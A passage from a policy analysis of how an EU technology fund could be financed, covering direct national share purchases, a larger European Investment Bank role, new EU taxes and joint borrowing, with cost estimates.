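Governments could also buy into the fund directly, without all 27 having to agree. If they supplied the whole €7.1 billion in proportion to their shares in the European Investment Bank, Germany, France and Italy would each pay about €1.3 billion. EU accounting rules make this easier than a grant, because buying shares on market terms does not normally add to a government's deficit, although borrowing the money still adds to its debt.

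This route should appeal to countries that want a smaller EU budget, such as Germany and the Netherlands, because they could decide for themselves how much to invest. Seven governments have already pledged about €2 billion to the European Tech Champions Initiative in this way. But countries with few large technology companies have little reason to join, and the countries that do pay will expect investments at home. France supports the fund most strongly but has one of the largest deficits in the euro area.

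The EIB Group could contribute more than in the illustration. Draghi's report recommended that it take more risk and make more equity investments, and the Jacques Delors Centre would consider a larger mandate for direct stakes. In 2024 the EIB's owners raised the limit on its lending from 250 to 290 per cent of its subscribed capital, without paying in new money. The higher limit helps more with loans than with shares, which tie up more of the bank's capital because they can lose their entire value. A large equity programme might need a capital increase, which all 27 governments would have to approve. Governments that benefit from the bank's cheap loans have good reason to protect its credit rating.

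### New EU taxes and joint borrowing

The Commission wanted to pay for a larger budget with new EU revenue so that national contributions would "remain constant", as von der Leyen put it in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. Costa has proposed five new sources, including a tax on digital services, and Parliament's negotiators support a digital levy. Zhu and colleagues report that Ireland objects that the tax would harm competitiveness, while Luxembourg fears American retaliation. New EU revenue needs unanimous agreement among governments and approval in every member state, so it is unlikely to rescue the fund if the budget talks go badly.

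Joint borrowing could raise the money much faster. The Commission said in June that it was willing to consider it for the fund, and Draghi and Macron have both argued for more common debt. Merz opposes any new EU debt, and the Dutch government has long been wary of it. The pandemic debt strengthens their case, because the June draft sets aside €149 billion in 2025 prices for repayments and interest on it over seven years, three-quarters as much as it gives the Competitiveness Fund.

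The sum for the technology fund would be far smaller. If the EU borrowed €4.5 billion at 3 per cent, interest would cost €135 million a year, or a little under €1 billion over the seven-year budget. But the companies it invested in might pay nothing back for 10 or 15 years, so taxpayers would have to cover the interest in the meantime, and the principal too if the investments failed.

A group of willing governments could borrow without the others, as they did for the €90 billion loan to Ukraine, for which the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia took on no obligations. Merz opposes repeating that arrangement even for Ukraine, so he is unlikely to accept it for technology companies.
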